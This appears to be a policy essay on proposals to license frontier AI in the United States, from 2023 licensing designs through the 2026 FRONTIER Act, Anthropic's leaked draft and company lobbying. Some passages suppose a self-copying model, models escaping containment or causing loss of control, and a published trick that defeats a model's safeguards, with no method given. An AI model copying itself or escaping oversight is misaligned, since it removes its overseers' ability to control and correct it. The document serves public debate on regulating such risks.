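In September the company applies to release the model. The model completes nine steps when its safeguards are removed, but refuses to begin when they are in place. Auditors spend six weeks trying to get around the safeguards and fail. The regulator allows the company to offer the model through a chatbot and to other companies' software, but not to publish the weights, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards. The company must report misuse every three months and serious incidents immediately.

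The following February, a customer publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards. The company cannot fix it within the week the regulator allows, so the regulator suspends the deployment licence and the company switches the model off. Thousands of businesses lose a service they had built products on. The regulator might have spared some of them by letting the company keep serving customers whose identity it had verified.

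The hardest part of this regime is setting the limit. The training run stopped under a limit of seven but would have continued under a limit of nine, and in 2023 nobody had the evidence to choose between them.

### Drugs, experimental aircraft and pathogens

Supporters of licensing often pointed to industries that already need permission. At the May hearing, Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before companies deployed AI widely. Anderljung and colleagues made the same comparison for deployment licences, and compared development licences to those for experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens.

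Drug approval is a good comparison for the burden of proof. A drug company needs clearance to begin testing on people and must produce evidence before it can sell the drug, and the FDA can withdraw approval if patients suffer unexpected harm. The evidence behind an AI licence would be much weaker. A drug is one substance approved for particular conditions, so a trial can measure a few outcomes chosen in advance. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its abilities change when customers fine-tune it or connect it to other software. One reason to want a licence even if the evidence is poor is that a model could help someone carry out a biological attack on people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it.

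The Federal Aviation Administration lets people fly unproven aircraft under an experimental certificate, with limits on where they fly and whom they carry. A development licence would similarly let a company build and test a risky model inside a secure data centre before anyone had shown it to be safe. But containing a model is much harder than keeping an aircraft away from towns. A crash is obvious and its damage is limited to one place, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights without the developer noticing, and the copy would work as well as the original.

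Pathogens are the better comparison for theft. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that keep certain dangerous microbes and toxins must register, submit staff to security checks and admit inspectors. A small stolen sample can be enough because microbes multiply, much as a thief can copy stolen weights. But the government has a list of dangerous microbes, and nobody can write such a list for models that companies have not trained yet, so officials would have to use a proxy such as compute. Strict limits on anthrax also affect few legitimate users, whereas a frontier model might have hundreds of millions.

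### What critics said against licences

In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A licence can prevent misuse only if people without one cannot get a comparable model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was hopeless to try to restrict access in this way, because training was getting cheaper, the methods were widely known and capable models were already in circulation.

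Falling costs would make licensing harder to enforce over a period of years. If matching a $70 million model costs only about $1.6 million three years later, no licensing office could keep track of everyone who can afford it. Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence would still delay the spread of each new capability, giving defenders time to repair software or stockpile vaccines. This is a decent argument for software, where a repair may take weeks, but a weaker one for pandemics, which take years to prepare for.

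Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licences could make matters worse. If only a few companies had them, thousands of products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw would affect them all. This is a serious problem for ordinary failures, such as a model that gives bad medical advice. It matters less for deliberate mass harm, because an attacker needs only the most poorly guarded model, and more models from more companies would give the attacker more chances to find one that works.

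Jeremy Howard objected that controlling models leaves full access with a few companies and whoever steals from them, an objection that applies most strongly to licences. Anderljung and colleagues partly conceded the point, acknowledging that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences and that governments could abuse their new authority. They suggested strong action against abuses of market dominance, and public support for wide access to low-risk, high-benefit AI. These measures would help against an ordinary monopoly but do not address Howard's fear of unequal access to the most powerful models, which are the ones a licence would restrict.

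A cruder version of the argument was that big companies wanted licensing in order to keep competitors out. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the debate to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists and profit-seeking bootleggers both wanted to ban alcohol. He cast some AI executives as the bootleggers, who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests.

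There was some evidence for the charge. Altman and Microsoft, both leaders in the market, had asked for licences within ten days of each other, and TIME reported that June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act that would have affected its products. But Matheny had no model to sell, and Hawley and Blumenthal were critics of the technology companies. Andreessen also had an interest, as an investor in start-ups that a licence might burden. These motives don't show whether licences would reduce the risk.

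Whether licences would keep competitors out depends on the threshold. Suppose the paperwork, audits and security for a licence cost $2 million more than a careful company would spend anyway. That adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, the white paper's rough figure for 10^26 operations, but 40% to a $5 million run, so a threshold that leaves out the smaller run protects most start-ups. Computing gets cheaper, though, and if a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much after three years, the same 10^26 operations cost about $37 million and the licence adds more than 5%. A threshold that was harmless to competition at first could become a barrier if officials never revised it.

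Anderljung and colleagues also recognised the danger of regulatory capture, and thought a regulator with its own experts would be harder to mislead. They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. They conceded that licences could slow innovation, including safety research, and that rules made too early might entrench a poor understanding of the technology. In their summary, they called designing a balanced regime "a difficult challenge", given the risks of overregulating and of moving too slowly.

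In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (November 2023), Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, considered whether any government institution could regulate AI effectively. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that each had technical and institutional problems that its supporters tended to overlook. A licensing office would need standards that nobody had agreed on and experts whom the government had trouble hiring. Licensing might also backfire, for example by protecting the largest companies from competition instead of making AI safer.

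Events since then support Guha and colleagues. An office as short of money and leaders as the government's existing centre for testing AI could not have judged the model in the example above, let alone ten at once. This supports building the capacity before requiring licences, as the white paper had recommended. The usual reply is that regulators learn by regulating, and that Congress could give a new agency money and better salaries. The case for waiting is weaker if Congress is willing to pay for both the capacity and the licensing.

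### Why the executive order had no licence

Executive Order 14110 contained none of the five prominent licensing proposals that had been circulating for weeks or months when Biden signed it.

In 2023 no statute let an agency require a licence to train or release general-purpose AI models. A president can direct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to command private companies. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because no law allowed the seizure. The Defense Production Act gave Biden a basis for demanding information, though even that was disputed. The emergency powers behind the rules for cloud providers covered only foreign transactions. Congress would have had to create and fund an independent licensing body like the one in the senators' framework.

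Biden had a few narrower options. He could have made some kind of approval a condition of selling AI to the government. Another option was export controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad, so the government could license the export of some models, though not their training or release at home. In January 2025, the administration used this power in its AI Diffusion Framework, which required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The next administration withdrew the rule in May.

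Officials' own preferences are harder to establish. The order and the White House's announcement set out the duties to test and report but don't explain the absence of a licence. When Biden signed the order, he said Congress still needed to act, which is consistent with wanting either licences or something milder. Officials' later position on models with openly published weights is clearer. The order had told the Commerce Department to study these models, and in July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor their risks but not restrict them for the time being. The agency based that recommendation on the evidence then available, and was not forced into it by a lack of legal authority.

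### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme offering standardised and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause dangerous incidents. The Energy Department was a natural choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and already run classified tests on some of the world's largest computers.

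Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in testing before they could put their models on the market. This was stricter than the voluntary agreements that NIST's centre had made, but it was not quite the licence that senators had proposed in 2023, which depended on a company's risk management, data governance and incident reporting. The bill required developers to submit to the tests but set no score that a model had to reach, so a developer could release a model that did badly unless Congress acted on the results.

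Congress has not passed the bill. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). President Trump's order of June 2026 expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

### The FRONTIER Act: a licence for the evaluators

The most important of the 2026 bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft also covered subjects such as worker training, cybersecurity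 and international standards.

The bill does contain a licence, but the developer does not need it. The licence is for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would evaluate the largest developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties, for companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations:

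- Every such developer publishes a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks before or when it deploys the model.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, also registers with the Commerce Department, publishes a safety framework, follows it and pays for an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, also hires a licensed evaluator, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

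These levels directly address the complaint about barriers to entry. But a newcomer that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $3 billion would have no licensed evaluator, however dangerous its model might be.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an evaluator seeking a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods current. A new under secretary at Commerce would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the evaluator was independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence on grounds that include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

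This design is a sensible response to Guha and colleagues. The government would need only enough experts to judge the evaluators, not to test every model, and the evaluators would have a strong reason to report unfavourable results. Much would depend on whether Commerce revoked licences, and officials might hesitate to close an evaluator if only three were qualified.

Unlike the 2023 proposals, the bill also sets a general standard for acceptable risk. Evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a single incident involving weapons, crimes by an unsupervised model, or loss of control causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

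Weighing benefits against risks sounds moderate, but it could permit a great deal. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so on a simple comparison the model passes easily. Few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster from each new model, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers. The under secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill does not say how cautious they should be.

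The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model by issuing an emergency order. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

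In the example of the self-copying model, the company would not have needed permission to start training, and the eighth step would not have stopped the run automatically. The run would have stopped only if the evaluator decided that the danger was imminent and the Secretary agreed. This approach spares companies long waits for approval, but it would also let them sell a model that might be dangerous if no one could show that it was.

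The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. It also tells them to take account of better algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It resembles the FRONTIER Act in outline, with private evaluators and the Commerce Department in charge, but removes the licence for evaluators and makes it harder to stop a model.

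Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would only have to register with Commerce. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to other agencies. A rule against paying for a particular result would not prevent this, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have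 a reason to please its client.

Commerce could block a model only by convincing a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and reach the same scale of casualties or damage as in the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not issuing an order.

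| | Developer licences (2023 designs) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Developers, and data centres in Microsoft's plan | Evaluators of the largest developers | Nobody |
| If officials do nothing | The company has to wait | The company can release the model | The company can release the model |
| How to stop a model | The regulator refuses or withdraws permission | Commerce issues a temporary order | Commerce persuades a federal court |
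| Who has to make the case | The company | Commerce, at a hearing after the order | Commerce, before the order |

Hashim argued that the draft could make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but keep state laws that protect children. Anthropic's bill was also written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Because the Commerce Department would have had no power to tighten the rules, only a new act of Congress could have done so.

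One argument for involving a judge is that officials might use a safety power to punish a company. Anthropic had good reason to fear this, because earlier in 2026 the administration had required it to suspend access to one of its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The FRONTIER Act already protects companies from arbitrary orders through time limits, a hearing and appeals. It lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards, which is better when a model may be about to cause a disaster. But these protections could come too late for a company if a groundless order shut down its main product for 45 days.

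The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credited it with good provisions on companies' security and with ways to handle models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

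The FRONTIER Act has made little progress either. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

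## What each company asked for, and which regulator it wanted

The companies that a licence or a testing rule would have covered spent the spring and summer of 2023 telling Washington what they wanted. Their executives testified to the Senate, and several companies published policy papers. In April the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had also asked for advice on holding AI companies accountable. It received more than 1,400 comments by its June deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*

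The table compares the positions from those months. "Silent" means that the company's main public documents took no position.

| Company | Licence | Outside testing | Reporting | Regulator | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for future models more capable than those shown to be safe | Yes, before release | Consider registering large training runs | A new agency, in Altman's spoken testimony; silent in writing | Kept its best models private; wanted open projects left alone below a threshold |
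| Microsoft | Yes, for models and data centres | Yes, before release | Notice of large training runs; possible reports from data centres | A new agency | Noted that many experts thought secrecy essential |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Not in its policy agenda; an executive called it worth exploring | Independent risk assessments for high-risk uses, by insiders or outsiders | Results of those assessments; silent on training runs | Existing agencies, advised by NIST | Silent |
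| Anthropic | Silent | Yes, with a required pass before release | A confidential registry of large training runs | NIST to oversee testing | Strict security for frontier models |
| Meta | Silent | Silent on a legal duty | Silent | Silent | Favoured open release |
| IBM | Silent in May, opposed by September | Silent; companies would assess high-risk uses themselves | Technical details and training data | Existing agencies, with an advisory centre | Silent |

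### A new agency or the existing ones

The main evidence that OpenAI supported a new agency is Altman's oral testimony at the May hearing. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models, and suggested that licensing computing providers could help with enforcement. It compared AI licensing to the licences governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but didn't name an office to issue the AI licences.

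Microsoft divided AI into layers and proposed different rules for each. Existing law would cover applications, and a new agency would cover the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft's reason was the unpredictability that the white paper also stressed. It thought American developers held themselves to high standards, but that the country should not rely on their good judgement, and that other developers would be careless or hostile.

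Microsoft also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controls electricity grids, water systems, traffic and other critical infrastructure. Such a system would have to detect unintended behaviour and be able to shut itself off. Its operator would have to test it regularly and run it only in a licensed data centre, where staff could intervene if its own controls failed. This part of the plan regulates a use of AI, although it relies on data-centre licences.

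Google and Google DeepMind proposed the main alternative in their joint comment to the NTIA. They wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central agency such as NIST would inform the regulators of particular sectors, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", as quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023). Health regulators, for instance, would supervise medical AI and financial regulators would supervise AI in banks, both with technical guidance from NIST. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave the reason in an interview quoted in Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*: "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas".

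IBM wanted much the same arrangement but based it on regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a principle it called "precision regulation". The law would define in advance which uses were high-risk. According to Montgomery, companies would have to assess the effects of such systems, test them for bias and attest that they had done so, and whoever deployed the systems would have to keep testing them. American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks* traces the idea to a 2020 post by IBM's policy lab. IBM therefore developed the policy before ChatGPT was released and did not design it with such general models in mind.

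In The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, Montgomery argued that a new agency would take years to build, compete with other agencies for money and staff, and complicate existing overlaps in authority. Montgomery wanted Congress to focus instead on "making every agency an AI agency". For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would regulate self-driving cars and get money to hire AI experts. A new centre of competence, in the White House or the General Services Administration, would advise the agencies but not regulate anyone.

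The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested. Microsoft's blueprint quoted with approval Google's advice that sector regulators should apply their existing powers to AI. IBM wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data, a requirement that applies to models rather than uses. The main disagreement was over whether anyone should supervise a general-purpose model before someone put it to a particular use.

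Suppose a company releases a model that hospitals use to sort emergency patients and that could also help someone make a pathogen. Under all three plans, health regulators could examine the hospital product. Under Microsoft's, a new agency could also refuse the model a licence because of the pathogen risk. Under Google's and IBM's, it is unclear which agency would handle that risk, since no sector regulator supervises a person growing a pathogen in a garage.

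NIST could not easily fill the gap. The Washington Examiner pointed out that it had no power to enforce its guidance and would have needed a new law to get it. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* accepted the hub-and-spoke design only if the hub had real regulatory authority, and noted that NIST did not want to become a regulator. NIST's lack of authority is a serious objection to the plan for frontier models, but not for medical or financial AI, where the spokes already have enforcement powers.

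Consumer Reports wanted the Federal Trade Commission to take the lead in regulating AI. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, pointed out that existing rules applied to some uses of AI.

Each company's choice of regulator suited its business. OpenAI and Microsoft had a lead that licensing might protect, Google already dealt with many sector regulators, and IBM sold AI to banks and other regulated businesses.

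### Google's policy agenda

Google had set out its wider programme on 19 May in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023). Google's paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, has three parts, on opportunity, responsibility and security.

In the longest part, on opportunity, Google asked governments to fund basic research, give academics and smaller companies access to computing power and data, retrain workers, and make it easier for foreign experts to immigrate. It also wanted legal changes that would help a company like Google. Privacy law would let models learn incidentally from personal information on the open web, copyright law would allow "appropriate and fair use" of protected works, and competitors would get protection from antitrust law when they worked together on AI safety.

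Under "responsibility", regulators would explain how their existing powers applied to AI and report where they lacked the capacity to use them. Developers of high-risk systems would have to:

- document what a system was for, how people should not use it and what risks were known;
- have independent experts assess the risks, though the experts could be the company's own employees;
- disclose the results, except for trade secrets and controlled technology.

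Companies that broke the rules would get a reasonable chance to fix the problem before facing proportionate penalties. Google also acknowledged a drawback of regulating by risk, since strict rules for the most dangerous applications could discourage some of the most valuable ones.

The definition of "high-risk" matters most for frontier models. Google applied the term to systems "intended for use" in applications that could seriously harm people or property, or cut off access to essential services. A general-purpose chatbot is intended for almost any use, so its developer could argue that the duties fell on the hospital or bank that adopted it. Misusing the chatbot to plan an attack would fall outside the definition.

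The part on security came closer to the white paper. Google recommended new trade controls on some AI software and joint research on AI safety. It also recommended that governments "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which systems might need more oversight, but it did not suggest a number or say what the oversight would involve. Walker went slightly further in June and called licensing for large models worth exploring, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), which summarised a Washington Post interview. Google therefore opposed a new agency more clearly than it opposed licences.

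### Amodei's test for new models

On 25 July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked a Senate subcommittee to require that new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). This proposal did not fit either camp. Amodei did not use the word "licence", but a company would need somebody's permission before it could sell a model.

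Amodei's argument began with the speed of progress. He estimated an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. The slowest combination gives

2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7

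times as much power each year, and the fastest gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. After two years the increase is between 32-fold and 400-fold. Such a wide range is not much of a forecast, but even the low end means that a law written for the models of 2023 would soon be dealing with very different ones.

He then divided the risks by when he expected them. Bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy were already present or imminent. Autonomous systems that might threaten humanity were further away and hard to make policy for. He wanted senators to focus on the two to three years in between, when AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology.

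Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. Some steps require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that existing models could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from that and saw a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, models would be able to supply all of it within two to three years.

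Senators had to take most of this on trust, because Amodei only outlined the results and offered the details in private. The warning later gained some support. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic called the step a precaution and had not established that the model could provide that help.

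Amodei's testimony made three recommendations. First, the government should secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to trained models, and hold frontier developers to strict cybersecurity standards. Second, it should require testing, with national security risks as the top priority. Third, it should fund research on testing, since nobody could yet find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing the model widely. In the hearing record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Amodei added that outside organisations and government security experts should do some of the testing.

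Amodei also told senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". No other company in the table told Congress this so plainly. His plan had the strictest standard of the six but one of the weakest regulators, because he suggested that NIST oversee the process and NIST could not stop anyone from releasing a model.

In its comment to the NTIA, Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers enter large training runs in a confidential government registry before starting them, giving the type of model, the computing equipment, the expected completion date and a safety plan. Auditors would need to understand machine learning and be able to protect a company's secrets. Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* discussed a possible role for the NTIA as a coordinating body that would set standards with NIST and other agencies.

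Hawley used much of his time at the hearing to ask who owned Anthropic. Amodei agreed that press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10% sounded broadly correct, though Google had no seats on the board. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The companies making proposals in 2023 were therefore not all independent of one another, although Google and Anthropic still disagreed about what to require.

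### Meta and the open release of models

Meta focused on whether models should be released openly, a question most of the other companies avoided. On 18 July it published the weights of Llama 2, free for research and most commercial use, with a list of forbidden uses. It argued that thousands of outside developers could test an open model and find its problems faster than one company could.

Meta later made its case for open models more fully to the NTIA. According to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, Meta argued that closed models often only appear secure because flaws can go undetected for a long time. If someone hacks a closed model, it said, only the developer has the information needed to limit the damage. Meta also argued that open models spread the benefits beyond the largest companies, and that American restrictions would let other countries take the lead.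 It wanted developers to decide how openly to release each model.

Outside scrutiny works well for open software because users want to install the fixes, but a person who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old version.

According to the U.S. Senate's record of the July hearing, Yoshua Bengio said that training a leading model might cost $100 million, but that anyone could cheaply retrain a published one to produce deepfakes or pose as an internet troll. He advised governments to stop the release of more such models while only a few companies could make them.

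Meta (2024) acknowledged that it had sometimes withheld tools because the risks were too high. In June 2023, for example, it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but kept the model private. Meta and its critics therefore agreed that some models were too dangerous to publish, but disagreed about whether the company or the government should decide which ones.

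The companies with closed models had commercial reasons too. Altman told senators that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, in part to protect its intellectual property.

### OpenAI's international authority

Six days after the May hearing, Altman and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a much stronger regulator for much more capable AI. They wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

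OpenAI suggested that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast the best systems' capabilities could grow each year. It also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, undergo audits and tests, and accept limits on deployment. Companies could start by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. OpenAI hoped that officials could identify projects above the threshold by tracking computing power and energy use.

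The authority would deal only with risks to humanity's existence and would leave it to each country to decide matters such as what AI may say. OpenAI did not want licences or audits for systems below the threshold. It thought existing models posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and that society's usual approaches to such risks were adequate.

In *IAEA AI model has already failed*, Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute objected that the comparison with the IAEA was a poor recommendation. The agency's record is mixed at best. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Inspections can reveal that a country is breaking the rules, but other governments still have to agree on a response. An AI authority would have the same weakness, and models would be harder to inspect than uranium because they can be copied.

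The founders also gave two reasons for building something they thought so dangerous. They expected enormous benefits, and they believed that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. This is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a slowdown, which the yearly limit they proposed would have produced.

### What Congress had on the table

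Each company's plan required some action by Congress, which had several bills to choose from.

On 18 May 2023 Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced his Digital Platform Commission Act, expanded to cover AI. It would create a five-member commission that could write rules, investigate companies and impose fines. The commission could place extra duties, such as audits, on platforms it considered systemically important. No other proposal in Congress came closer to creating a new agency with a wide remit, but Bennet had designed it for social networks and other large online services, so a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers might not have qualified. In July, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another commission, which would have licensed the largest technology platforms.

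Ted Lieu's National AI Commission Act, introduced in June with Republican Ken Buck and Democrat Anna Eshoo, would have put off the decision. Twenty commissioners, half chosen by each party, would have studied how the government regulated AI and whether it needed a new body to do so. They would have delivered an interim report after six months, a final report after a year and a follow-up after two years, which was slow for anyone who believed Amodei's estimate of two to three years.

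Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation framework on 21 June. SAFE stood for security, accountability, protecting the country's democratic foundations, and explaining how AI systems reach their answers. The framework listed aims but did not name a regulator. Schumer planned to develop legislation from the AI Insight Forums. At the first one, in September, he asked the executives and others present whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Everyone raised a hand, but by then agreement on that question was easy to get and gave senators little information.

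Congress passed none of these proposals.

### How the companies lobbied

In September 2022, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME reported this on 20 June 2023, using documents from the European Commission. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on the companies that applied a model to a risky purpose.

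OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views, and that the law and the technology had both changed a great deal since. The timing partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT. The argument is also consistent with its statement in May that existing models needed no special regulation. But OpenAI had argued in Brussels, as IBM did, for regulating uses, while in Washington it was known as the company asking for licences. In both places, the strictest rules would have applied to products OpenAI did not yet sell.

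American lobbying disclosures are less informative, because companies have to report how much they spend and which issues and bills they discuss, but not which side they take. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta spent about $19 million in 2023, but that figure covers lobbying on all subjects.

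California's SB 1047 was a better test of what the companies wanted, because in 2024 they had to take a position on an actual bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove the bill's new regulatory office and most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it requested, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

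OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with what it had said in 2023, though by then Congress had gone more than a year without passing any. Anthropic's request is harder to reconcile with Amodei's testimony, since requiring models to pass tests before release is a way of acting before harm. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too new for officials to prescribe good practices, and that holding developers responsible for the results would work better. Amodei had also called the science immature in 2023, but had concluded that the government should pay to improve it.

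### How the positions changed

OpenAI changed its position the most. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, it warned of "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep people from the benefits of AI. It proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

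When asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of rules that went too far as he learned more about how the world works. The other reason for his wariness was competition with China, the subject of the hearing. People had already raised both concerns in 2023, when Google and IBM warned against a new agency and Eric Schmidt warned against helping China.

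Altman's two positions are harder to reconcile because OpenAI became more opposed to approval as its products came closer to the dangerous models he had wanted to license in 2023. Two months after the 2025 hearing, OpenAI began treating its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards as a precaution.

Microsoft also changed its emphasis. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) told senators in September 2023 that legislation had a critical role in ensuring effective oversight of AI, and supported the Blumenthal–Hawley framework with its independent licensing body. In 2025 Microsoft asked the White House for investment in infrastructure, training in AI skills, access to data and faster permits for data centres and energy projects, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The difference is partly because the White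 House had asked for ideas on promoting American AI.

Google's position changed the least. It still wanted an approach based on risk and existing regulations, but in 2025 it also asked the federal government to override "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", which the states had barely begun to write in 2023. IBM also kept to its principle and became more specific about licences. In September 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called for open innovation instead of a licensing regime, and that December IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance to promote open AI.

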